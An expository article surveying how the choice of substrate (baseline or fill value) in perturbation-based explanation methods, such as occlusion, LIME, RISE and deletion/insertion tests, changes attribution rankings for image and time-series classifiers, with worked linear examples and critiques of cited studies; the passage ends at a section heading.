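# How the choice of perturbation changes explanations of machine-learning models, and why no choice has been shown to be robust

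## How perturbation explanations work and what a substrate is

Perturbation-based explanation is a family of techniques for finding out which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model when it made a particular prediction. The user alters part of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. If a classifier's confidence in "dog" collapses when a grey patch covers the animal's face, the face gets a high importance score. If the confidence barely moves when the patch covers the lawn, the lawn gets a low one. None of this requires access to the model's internals, so the same procedure works for photographs, sound, text and tables of numbers. These techniques belong to a larger class, attribution methods, which give each input feature a score for its influence on one prediction. (Other attribution methods work from gradients and never cover anything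 up.)

Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a region of the input means putting something else there, such as black pixels, an average colour, random noise or a piece of a different picture. This replacement is the *substrate*. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that masking always substitutes one thing for another, so every output is a joint response to what stayed and what was put in.

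Researchers more often call a substrate a "baseline", as in the "baseline image" of *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021). García-Peguinho and colleagues use "fill". *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) uses "reference value" for the output of an "in-filling function", and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) uses "perturbation type". Other terms include "replacement value", "imputer" and "occlusion strategy". "Baseline" can be confusing because researchers also use it for the simple method, such as a random ranking, that a new method has to beat.

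### From a mask to a score

The steps are the same whatever the data. Choose a region, replace it, run the model on the altered input, score the change, and repeat with other regions until every feature has a score. The replacement step fits on one line:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · s

Here x is the original input, s is the substrate, and m is the mask, with one number per feature. A feature keeps its original value where m is 1, takes the substrate's value where m is 0, and gets a blend of the two where m is in between. The multiplication is feature by feature.

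Occlusion is the simplest case. To find out whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Here m is 0 inside the square and s is grey. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives an algorithm for the scoring, which computes the proportional drop in the output for each mask, credits it to the hidden pixels, adds up the credits over all masks and normalises the total.

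LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), hides many regions at once. It cuts an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and greys out random subsets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present. An altered image at distance D from the original has weight exp(−D²/σ²) in the fit, so closer images count for more, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Each superpixel's coefficient is its importance. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out superpixels.

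RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks and a substrate of zero, which shortens the formula to m · x. A pixel's importance is the model's average output over all the masks that leave it visible. Switching off individual pixels can make the output erratic, and there are too many possible masks to try them all, so RISE makes each mask by drawing a small random grid, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount.

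Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimise the mask instead of sampling it. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop, and their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score up. They tried three substrates: a constant average colour, Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel, and blur. Blur fits the general formula only loosely, because the mask sets the width of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing in a fixed blurred image. The mask is also reversed in their printed equation for blur, where 1 gives the strongest effect.

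Two of the optimised masks lowered the class score without removing the object. One drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. The other, which used the constant substrate, added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi found constant and noise substrates more prone to such artefacts than blur, because those substrates make hard colour contrasts easy to produce. They used blur for most of their results, jittered the mask and penalised irregular shapes.

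*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (a prediction, or the loss over a dataset), and how it summarises each feature's influence. Occlusion, RISE and LIME for images all examine a single prediction and replace removed features with a fixed value, but they summarise influence differently. Occlusion uses the drop in the prediction when one region is removed, RISE uses the mean output when the region is present, and LIME uses a coefficient. The extended version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), combines the choices in new ways to build more than 60 new methods. Because the choices can be made separately, one can change only s and keep everything else fixed.

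Saying that pixels were replaced with zero does not fully specify a substrate, because the colour that zero represents depends on how the images were preprocessed. Covert and colleagues list occlusion under "zeros", while Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. The two descriptions probably agree, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average image from every picture before training, so a zero is an average-coloured pixel. In another pipeline, a zero is black. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans with rescaled intensities, uses −10 for "black" and 10 for "white", both outside the range of the test images.

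### One known model, three explanations

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much the explanation depends on s. Let f = 2x₁ + x₂ and x = (1, 4), so f(x) = 6. The explanation records how far f falls when each feature is replaced on its own. Replacing xᵢ with sᵢ lowers f by wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight.

| Substrate (s₁, s₂) | Fall when x₁ goes | Fall when x₂ goes | Apparent finding |
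|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 4 | x₂ matters more |
| (−2, 3) | 6 | 1 | x₁ matters far more |
| (3, 4) | −4 | 0 | x₁ works against the output, x₂ does nothing |

The order and sign of the scores change with the substrate, even though the model is fully known and its weights are 2 and 1 everywhere. Each score is one of the model's weights multiplied by the difference between the input and the substrate, which the user chooses. Every row is correct, but each answers a slightly different question because it uses a different substrate.

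### What a substrate destroys and what it leaves

Real substrates fall into a handful of families.

| Family | Typical form | What it destroys | What it preserves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Zero, black, grey, dataset average | All detail in the region | Adds a flat patch, often with hard edges |
| Noise | Random values, uniform or Gaussian | All detail in the region | Adds fine-grained texture; can keep overall colour statistics |
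| Blur | Gaussian smoothing | Edges and fine texture | Keeps large shapes and colours |
| Local statistics | Average of the same recording, values extended from neighbouring pixels | Pattern inside the region | Keeps the general level of the surroundings |
| Patch from another example | The same region from a different picture, or values from another row of data | The link between the region and the rest of the input | Keeps realistic values; can bring in evidence for another class |
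| Shuffled values | The same values in a new order | Order and position | Keeps the average and the spread |
| Generated content | Inpainting by a generative model | Whatever the surroundings do not imply | Keeps plausibility |

Researchers have been swapping one family for another since at least 2014. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes work from that year that replaced Zeiler and Fergus's grey square with a patch of random pixels. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) makes a cleaner swap with LIME-G, a variant of LIME that uses generated content instead of grey and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

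Covert and colleagues' criterion is that a substrate removes something only if the output afterwards does not depend on the removed values. Blur fails this criterion, since a blurred mountain is still recognisably a large grey triangle. LIME for tabular data also fails, because it replaces a category with a *different* one, so the replacement carries information about the original. Shuffling within a region would fail too, as would any local average that includes the removed values. The mean fill that García-Peguinho and colleagues test is one such average, because they compute it for each frequency from the same clip they are masking.

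Some methods use many substrates and average the outputs. KernelSHAP, a popular attribution method, draws the replaced values from the dataset as a whole. Its parent method, SHAP, in principle draws them only from cases that match the features left in place, which avoids absurd combinations. *Explaining by Removing* argues that this conditional averaging is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a good argument about what "removed" should mean, but in practice the conditional distribution is hard to estimate for anything as large as an image.

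The same trade-off appears inside a network. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, treats the internal representation of an image region as the sum of a background component that fits the context and a component that carries evidence for the answer. An ideal substrate would delete only the evidence. Zero deletes both components, noise adds a random disturbance, and the mean roughly restores the background. In the paper's comparison, mean replacement had the best discrimination score (0.669, against 0.641 for zero and 0.629 for Gaussian noise). The lead is small, and the derivation assumes that the mean is close to the background component, which is the claim that needs to be shown.

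### Producing an explanation and testing one

A method such as occlusion needs a substrate to produce an explanation. Researchers also need one to test explanations for faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what the model used and not merely what looks sensible to a person. Even an explanation made without a substrate, such as a gradient map, is therefore tested with one. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that both producing and testing explanations rely on feature removal, and that the replacement can be anything from a mean value to the output of a diffusion model.

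Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two most familiar tests. *Deletion* removes the top-ranked pixels step by step and tracks the probability of the class; a fast fall, which gives a small area under the curve, counts as good. *Insertion* starts from an input made only of substrate and adds the top-ranked pixels first; a fast rise counts as good. For insertion they used a blurred copy of the image as the substrate, because an oval region of pixels inserted on a plain canvas can look like a balloon. The blurred copy also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier fills in small blurred regions from their surroundings, so blurring them hardly changes its output. These are sensible reasons for making the test respond, but they don't show whether another choice would rank the methods differently.

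Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had earlier used two removal orders. *Most relevant first* starts at the top of the ranking, and the output should fall quickly. *Least relevant first* starts at the bottom, and the output should stay high until late. The average gap between the two curves measures how well the ranking separates important regions from unimportant ones. With a single substrate, these orders produce the same images as deletion and insertion, because removing the least relevant 90 per cent of an image has the same result as adding the most relevant 10 per cent to a blank canvas.

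In their main experiments, Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform noise, up to 15.7 per cent of each image. They also compared four substrates on a dataset of scene photographs. Blur and a constant (the average colour at each location) left the most-relevant-first curve fairly flat, meaning that replacing the supposedly important regions did little to change the network's answer. Uniform noise, and noise drawn to match natural colour statistics, gave a much larger gap. However, all the rankings came from one attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and Samek and colleagues say the gap reflects the ranking, the classifier and the substrate together. The gap therefore can't identify the best substrate unless the ranking is already known to be right.

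In the two-feature model, an explanation made with substrate (0, 0) ranks x₂ first. When features are deleted in that order using (0, 0), f goes from 6 to 2 to 0, falling faster than under the opposite ranking (6, 4, 0). When the deletion test uses (−2, 3) instead, f goes from 6 to 5 to −1, falling more slowly than under the opposite ranking (6, 0, −1). The explanation therefore passes only the test that shares its substrate. García-Peguinho and colleagues describe this circularity as a known defect of faithfulness tests and therefore do not use such tests in their own study.

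Deletion's early steps also stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which uses a black image as the baseline, prefers deletion for this reason. It adds that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, so the choice of test also favours some methods over others.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

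A photograph with a grey square in it is *out of distribution*, meaning it is unlike the data the model learned from. When the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar square, and one cannot tell which from the output alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this problem for zeros, blur and values sampled from elsewhere in the dataset. A model never trained on such inputs is extrapolating, so its behaviour on them may not reveal how it handles ordinary inputs.

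According to Samek and colleagues, an ideal perturbation would remove information, add no spurious structure, leave the image statistics largely intact and keep the image close to real data. These requirements conflict, because the more naturally a substrate blends in, the greater the risk that it restores the information it was meant to remove.

Researchers have tried to get around this problem in several ways. One is to fill the gap with generated content, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this requires a second model whose own validity needs checking. Another is to train the model on masked inputs, so that a zero comes to mean "missing". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness, which requires both that an attribution predict the effect of an intervention and that the model have been trained on, or explicitly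 regularised for, the altered states involved. With a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, one can also block chosen patches inside the attention computation and insert no replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* includes this option alongside black, white and minimum-intensity masking.

These are useful, but they address only part of the problem. The model f = 2x₁ + x₂ has no training data and behaves identically at every point, so no input can be out of distribution for it, yet its explanation still reversed. Requiring realistic inputs narrows the choice of substrate but does not settle it.

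### A different kind of robustness

Researchers often call an explanation "robust" in another sense. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) gives the usual criterion, which is that a small change to the *input* should not substantially change the explanation. It also argues that inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model, and proposes judging similarity by the model's outputs. This kind of robustness is separate from sensitivity to the substrate, which concerns how the explanation changes when the input stays fixed and the substrate changes. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) likewise lists baseline choice, off-distribution inputs and the fragility of explanations as distinct issues.

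An explanation can be stable under small changes to the input and still depend on the choice of substrate. When x₂ increases from 4 to 4.01 in the two-feature model, its score rises by 0.01 under each of the three substrates, and the score of x₁ does not change. All three explanations are therefore robust by the usual criterion, but they disagree about which feature matters.

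## Image classification: rankings of explanation methods change with the substrate

In the two-feature model, changing the substrate of a deletion test turned a passing explanation into a failing one. Picard and colleagues, in *Back to the Baseline* (a manuscript dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025), looked for the same effect in networks that classify photographs. They used deletion to score more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, with over 2,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they changed the substrate, the ranking of the methods changed.

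Nine of their eleven substrates are ones a researcher might pick without much thought: zero, a random colour, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the picture, and the picture's pixels shuffled across the whole frame or within a small area. The other two scramble the picture's Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves. One shuffles the strengths of the waves and the other their phases, which determine where the crests fall.

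Insertion looked much steadier than deletion on the ResNet50, across 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations and nine substrates. Deletion was just as unreliable on the transformer, and insertion depended on the substrate much more than it had on the ResNet50.

A small example from Blücher and colleagues shows how far a method can move in the rankings. They ranked three common attribution methods. Saliency is the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer.

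| Substrate in the test | Removal order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a random training image | Most relevant first | IG | LRP | Saliency |
| Patch from a random training image | Least relevant first | LRP | Saliency | IG |
| Filling by a diffusion model | Most relevant first | LRP | Saliency | IG |
| Filling by a diffusion model | Least relevant first | IG | LRP | Saliency |

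IG ranks either first or last depending on the setup, so a researcher who wanted to promote it could choose a setup that favors it. But LRP beats saliency in all four rows, so part of the ranking doesn't change. The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found a smaller change in rankings. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best deletion scores under every substrate, but which came first depended on the substrate.

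Some of these changes in ranking may be noise, because different images favour different methods even when the substrate is fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) measured how consistent the rankings were from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The highest value was 0.48, for most relevant first with a mean substrate, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Averaging over thousands of images gives a more reliable ranking, but Blücher and colleagues used only 100.

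### Two propositions about linear models

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the conflict also appears in a linear model whose attributions can be worked out by hand. In an appendix, Picard and colleagues do this for six attribution methods, using f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Saliency gives wᵢ, the weight of the feature, as does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient-Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, gives wᵢxᵢ, as do occlusion with a zero substrate and IG with an all-zero reference. (The manuscript has ½wᵢxᵢ for IG, but the gradient equals wᵢ everywhere along the path, so the factor should be 1. The order is the same either way.) RISE gives b + ½(Σwⱼxⱼ + wᵢxᵢ), which puts the features in the same order as wᵢxᵢ. The six methods produce only two rankings, one by wᵢ and one by wᵢxᵢ.

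The first proposition is that with a zero substrate, ranking by wᵢxᵢ gives the best possible deletion score. To see why, write cᵢ for wᵢxᵢ and suppose the test deletes features in the order u₁, u₂, …, u_d. Each deletion lowers the output by that feature's c. The feature that goes first is missing from all d steps, the next from d − 1 steps, and so on, so the outputs add up to

Deletion = d·f(x) − [d·c(u₁) + (d − 1)·c(u₂) + … + 1·c(u_d)]

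A lower score is better, and the bracket has a minus sign in front of it, so the best order makes the bracket as large as possible. By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists run in the same order. The coefficients fall from d to 1, so the c values should also fall, starting with the feature with the largest wᵢxᵢ. The printed proof omits the minus sign, so its last expression is smallest for the opposite order, but the conclusion is correct once the sign is restored.

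The second proposition has a sign problem that is harder to repair. Here the substrate adds noise to the feature instead of replacing it, so xᵢ becomes xᵢ + ξ, where ξ is uniform between 0 and 1. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by wᵢ is now optimal, which would make saliency and SmoothGrad the winners. But ξ averages ½, so the expected score is

Deletion = d·f(x) + ½[d·w(u₁) + (d − 1)·w(u₂) + … + 1·w(u_d)]

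Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the score is lowest when the feature with the smallest weight is perturbed first, the reverse of the saliency ranking. In the two-feature model (weights 2 and 1, input (1, 4), output 6), saliency ranks x₁ first. Perturbing the features in that order gives expected outputs of 6, 7 and 7.5. Perturbing x₂ first gives 6, 6.5 and 7.5, and therefore a lower, better score.

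The proposition does hold if the test subtracts the noise, or if the noise has a negative average for some other reason. With subtraction, the saliency order gives 6, 5, 4.5, which beats 6, 5.5, 4.5. The proposition also holds with positive noise if all the weights are positive and the test rewards the largest change in the output in either direction. With zero-average noise, every ranking ties because the expected output doesn't change. If the test scored the squared change instead, the best ranking under zero-average noise would be by the absolute value of the weight.

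The uniform noise in Picard and colleagues' experiments also differs from the substrate in the proposition, because it replaces the pixel's old value with a random one. For a linear model, the expected fall is wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), and ranking pixels by this quantity generally matches neither of the two rankings. If each pixel is instead replaced with a fixed value sᵢ, the best deletion order ranks pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ). Each substrate therefore has its own optimal ranking, so the broader claim that choosing the substrate amounts to choosing the winner is true for linear models even without the second proposition.

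### Why insertion looks stable

Picard and colleagues extend both propositions to insertion by showing that, in a linear model, the best ranking for deletion is also the best for insertion. The sign correction applies here too. Insertion should therefore depend on the substrate as much as deletion does, but on the ResNet50 it appeared to depend on it less.

Picard and colleagues explain this by arguing that insertion mainly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images they classed as out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images. They conclude that the stability of insertion's rankings is no evidence of faithfulness.

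The 80 per cent figure is a good reason to distrust the insertion score, but it doesn't explain why different substrates should produce the *same* ranking. Methods that reveal broad, connected regions may do well on any substrate, since insertion tends to favour spread-out maps. Insertion became more sensitive to the substrate with the transformer, which fits the idea that the network's behaviour matters. Picard and colleagues suspect that the architecture and the data augmentation (the random alterations applied to training images) are responsible, but with only two networks to compare, this is still a guess.

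### Removing information while staying close to the training data

Even if every substrate favours some explanation method, some substrates may still be better than others. Picard and colleagues measure how well each substrate meets two of the requirements on Samek and colleagues' list, removing information and keeping the altered images close to the training data.

They tracked the removal of information throughout each test, including at the end, when only substrate remained. They also gave the ResNet pictures of substrate alone and looked at its five most probable classes. For some of the eight substrates tested this way, the network assigned a high probability to a particular class, even though the picture looks blank to a person.

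A nearest-neighbour score measured how close each altered image was to the training data. The network turns each image into a list of internal activations, and the score is the distance from the altered image's activations to those of the nearest training image. A large distance means the network's activations for the altered image are unlike those for any training image, however the image looks to a person.

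None of the tested substrates met both requirements. The better a substrate removed information, the further it took the images from the training data.

Deletion tests can still mislead when a generative model fills the removed regions with realistic content. Picard and colleagues use the well-known case of a classifier that recognises huskies and wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation ranks the snow highest, so the test removes it first, and the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. When the test later removes the dog, the generator puts snow there as well, *adding* evidence for the classifier's answer. The test would then penalise the explanation for correctly ranking the snow first. In another of their examples, one attribution method picked out scattered pixels and another picked out a structured region, but the generator restored much the same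 picture from both, so the deletion scores were identical.

They conclude that a substrate should not depend on the image it goes into, but should depend on the model. Their own substrate is a synthetic picture which they optimise so that the network's last layer receives an input of zero. In symbols, they look for

φ* = arg min over φ of ‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r·e^{iφ} ) ) ‖²

Here f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, F⁻¹ turns a Fourier description back into a picture, r contains the strengths of the waves, and φ contains their phases. They fix r at its average over the dataset, which gives the result roughly the texture statistics of natural photographs, and adjust only φ. If the optimisation succeeds, the last layer's output depends only on its built-in bias. They report that this substrate removes information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training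 data.

This construction is sensible but has several weaknesses. As Picard and colleagues acknowledge, the optimisation has many local solutions and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The closeness measure is also biased in favour of the new substrate. An image whose activations are all zero can't be further from the training data than the length of the smallest training activation vector, so part of the substrate's good score comes from how it is built. An image could also pass this test and still resemble nothing in ImageNet.

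Each network also needs its own substrate. Picard and colleagues made substrates for nine ImageNet models, and these varied substantially with architecture, training data and augmentation. Comparing explanations of two networks would therefore also mean comparing two substrates. More fundamentally, a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is right. Checking the ranking would require an image classifier whose important pixels were already known.

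### A reliability score from random removal

Blücher and colleagues start from the same worry about strange inputs but judge a substrate by the network's answer, using a score they call R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope). To compute it, remove regions of an image in random order, put the substrate in their place, and record the probability of the class the network originally predicted. The score is the average area under that curve:

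R-OMS = average over random orders π of AUC(π)

The score is near 1 if the network still recognises the picture when almost none of it is left, and near 0 if a few patches of substrate are enough to stop the network recognising it. Blücher and colleagues take a high score to mean that the network can still use the parts of the image that remain.

The "reference" in R-OMS is the original class, so the score ignores the network's confidence in other classes. A simpler score would measure confidence by the highest probability for *any* class, but the substrate can raise that probability again by introducing features of a different class. Pieces of a duck may make the network confidently predict "duck", and flat patches can make it predict "checkerboard".

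Diffusion filling had the highest R-OMS throughout. Patches from random training images scored low, even though each patch is natural, because they don't match the rest of the picture. The results also depended on how the network was trained. A standard ResNet50 could no longer recognise images filled with the dataset's mean colour, while a ResNet50 trained with heavier augmentation still classified them confidently. How artificial a substrate looks to a person is therefore a poor predictor of how a network will respond.

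The choice of substrate produced the largest typical spread in R-OMS (0.188), followed by the number of regions (0.074), the network (0.055), and the shape of the regions (0.037).

Picard and colleagues, by contrast, want a substrate to destroy information. A high R-OMS means that information about the original class is still available, but the score alone doesn't show whether the network handles the gap well or the generator has redrawn the removed object. So Blücher and colleagues rate diffusion filling as the most reliable option, while Picard and colleagues consider it too untrustworthy for testing explanations.

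Blücher and colleagues do have some evidence that the generator doesn't restore much class information. A vision transformer can omit patches without a generator, and its R-OMS under omission was close to its R-OMS under diffusion filling. The internal activations for the remaining patches were also similar. If the generator had been restoring a lot of class information, diffusion should have scored clearly higher. But this comparison removes patches at random from ordinary photographs. In the husky case, the test removes exactly the evidence the network relies on, and the surroundings contain enough of that evidence for the generator to restore it.

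### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tested how much the setup affects rankings by building 40 versions of the perturbation test, combining five substrates, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and the two ResNets. The substrates were the dataset mean, patches from training images, colours sampled from the picture, a simple inpainting algorithm that extends nearby pixels, and diffusion filling. They ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering in each version. Removing the most relevant features first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. In the versions with low R-OMS, the random ordering beat established methods.

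Not all of that variety comes from the substrate, because the 40 versions also differ in the number of regions and the network. Blücher and colleagues checked how well each factor predicted whether a ranking would agree with the most common one. For most relevant first, the substrate and the number of regions predicted agreement equally well (a correlation of 0.57). For least relevant first, the number of regions did better (0.53 against 0.41). Both comparisons favor the substrate, because the five substrates have no natural order and they reported the highest correlation over all possible orderings. For most relevant first, R-OMS predicted agreement better than any single factor (0.79).

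Their remedy is to combine the two removal orders. Let MIF be the area under the curve for most relevant first, LIF the area for least relevant first, and R the R-OMS score, which is what a random ranking gets in either test. An explanation's improvement over a random ranking is then

MRG = R − MIF  
LRG = LIF − R

and the sum of the two is the *symmetric relevance gain*:

SRG = MRG + LRG = LIF − MIF

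MRG and LRG are added because the substrate sets a ceiling on each. Areas lie between 0 and 1, so MRG can be at most R and LRG at most 1 − R. If a harsh substrate gives R = 0.2, removing the most relevant features first can improve on a random ranking by at most 0.2, so good and bad methods get similar scores. Removing the least relevant features first can gain up to 0.8. With a gentle substrate that gives R = 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. R cancels when the two are added, so the sum's ceiling is always 1.

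Experiments by Blücher and colleagues support this. The gap between the attribution methods' curves increased with R-OMS for most relevant first (a correlation of 0.88) and decreased with it for least relevant first (−0.92).

Samek and colleagues had already used this gap, which is insertion minus deletion when both tests share a substrate. (Degradation scores for time series use the same subtraction.) Blücher and colleagues added an explanation of why it should reduce the influence of the substrate, and a test. Across the 40 versions, SRG gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbours or of the weaker methods. In the abstract of the version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Blücher and colleagues say that this resolves the disagreement problem.

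The scores themselves also varied less. For LRP, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0110 for MRG and 0.0128 for LRG, but only 0.0005 for their sum, SRG. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between MRG and LRG, so when a change of setup made LRP look worse in one removal order, it made LRP look better in the other by nearly the same amount.

### What the subtraction leaves in place

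SRG cancels any effect that shifts both curves by the same amount, but not an advantage that a substrate gives to one attribution method but not another. In a designed experiment, such an advantage would count as an *interaction* between substrate and method.

In the two-feature model, the two removal orders for the explanation that ranks x₂ first differ only at the middle step. With the substrate (0, 0), the output there is 4 for least relevant first and 2 for most relevant first, so the gap is +2 and the explanation passes. With (−2, 3), the outputs are 0 and 5, so the gap is −5 and the explanation fails. Changing the substrate therefore reverses the result of the symmetric measure, as it did for plain deletion. Blücher and colleagues cite an earlier result, that both removal orders have the same optimum when the model is additive, as a motivation for combining them. But the shared optimum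 also means that the second order can't correct a mistake in the first for such a model.

The same kind of interaction appears in Blücher and colleagues' own data. Shapley values credit a feature with its average contribution over many combinations of the other features, and computing them requires a substrate. Blücher and colleagues computed them with four substrates, tested each version with the same four, and scored the results by SRG. The brackets give each explanation's distance from the one that shares the test's substrate.

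| Substrate in the test | Best explanation | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | Dataset mean | Training patch (−0.001) | Picture's colours (−0.011) | Simple inpainting (−0.044) |
| Training patch | Training patch | Picture's colours (−0.061) | Dataset mean (−0.065) | Simple inpainting (−0.072) |
| Picture's colours | Training patch (+0.002) | Picture's colours | Dataset mean (−0.007) | Simple inpainting (−0.036) |
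| Simple inpainting | Simple inpainting | Training patch (−0.048) | Picture's colours (−0.062) | Dataset mean (−0.070) |

The explanation made with simple inpainting ranks first in the test that uses simple inpainting and last in the other three. In three of the four tests, the explanation that shares the test's substrate wins, and in the fourth it narrowly loses. The circularity seen in the two-feature model therefore also occurs in a real network, even under the measure that was supposed to remove it.

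Blücher and colleagues are reassured that even the worst-matched Shapley values (0.40 when the test uses simple inpainting) beat the best alternative, LRP, at 0.35. That is a fair point about large differences. But sharing the test's substrate raised the score by 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 separating those Shapley values from LRP, or LRP from the best version of saliency (0.30). An advantage that large could easily change the order of methods with similar scores.

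### The retest by Picard and colleagues

Picard and colleagues tested SRG on their own collection, with 12 attribution methods, 10 substrates and the 14,000 explanations of the ResNet50. The ranking of the methods still changed with the substrate. They acknowledge that Blücher and colleagues achieved some stability, but say SRG is no more stable than insertion and deletion once the test includes other, equally acceptable substrates. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's lack of substrates that remove a lot of information.

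That explanation is probably incomplete. The earlier study did include the dataset mean, which both studies used, and patches from training images. Both substrates had low R-OMS scores on the standard ResNet50, meaning the network lost the original class quickly. Picard and colleagues also ranked twice as many attribution methods, so more methods were close enough to change places, and they used shuffled pixels and scrambled Fourier components, which the earlier study lacked. They chart the rankings but don't measure how well they agree, so their result is hard to compare with the 7 rankings in 40 versions. Together, the two studies suggest that SRG removes the disagreement that comes from some substrates being harsher than others, and that the amount left depends on which methods and substrates are compared.

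Changing the network or the dataset also changes the rankings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attribution methods on six architectures and four datasets, using both removal orders. The study found that rankings differed between settings, and that an earlier attempt to make such tests consistent did no better than simple baselines on more varied models and datasets.

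This makes abuse possible. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the choice of test settings as an adversarial attack, and shows that innocent-looking changes can greatly shift the outcome for several explanation methods and models. As a defence, it proposes ranking methods across many settings, so that nobody can win by picking a convenient one.

Recent work on new attribution methods has adopted parts of this advice. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores methods on 1,000 images by insertion minus deletion and acknowledges that these curves can be sensitive to the settings. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also reports that difference, averaged over black, mean and blurred substrates. Averaging makes it harder for a method to win because of a single favorable substrate, but it can also hide a reversal. A method that leads by 0.10 on black and trails by 0.02 on each of the others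 wins the average despite losing on two of the three. Reporting a separate score for each substrate would show such reversals.

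## Time-series classification: twenty-three perturbation methods compared

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace or the vibration of an engine. A grey patch in a photograph can pass for "nothing here", but a measurement has no obvious value for absence. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, give the example of electricity consumption. Zero originally means that no appliance is running, but researchers often rescale each series to an average of zero before training, after which zero means average consumption. In a heart trace or a recording of someone's movements, inactivity appears as a flat stretch, which can be at any value.

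Something still has to replace a removed part of a time series, so *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) divides the series into slices and replaces a slice with the matching slice of a *replacement series*. It defines six replacement series, using a reference set such as the test data.

| Replacement series | Value at time t |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Local mean | Average at time t over the reference set |
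| Global mean | Average over all times and all series |
| Local noise | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance found at time t |
| Global noise | Gaussian noise with the overall mean and variance |
| Sample | Value at time t in a randomly chosen series |

The first five are meant to contain no structure, though zero can create a sudden jump at the edge of a slice. Because the sample contains real structure, an explanation made with it shows how the two series differ, so it can miss a slice that matters to the prediction but looks the same in both. Mujkanovic and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over several samples from each class.

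All six assume that the model responds to shapes in time. If a classifier responds to a frequency instead, removing a spike also changes the frequencies, so the spike gets a high score even though the classifier doesn't respond to spikes themselves. The framework can also replace bands of frequencies, but the user then has to know whether the model responds to shapes or frequencies.

### An earlier comparison, using one removal order

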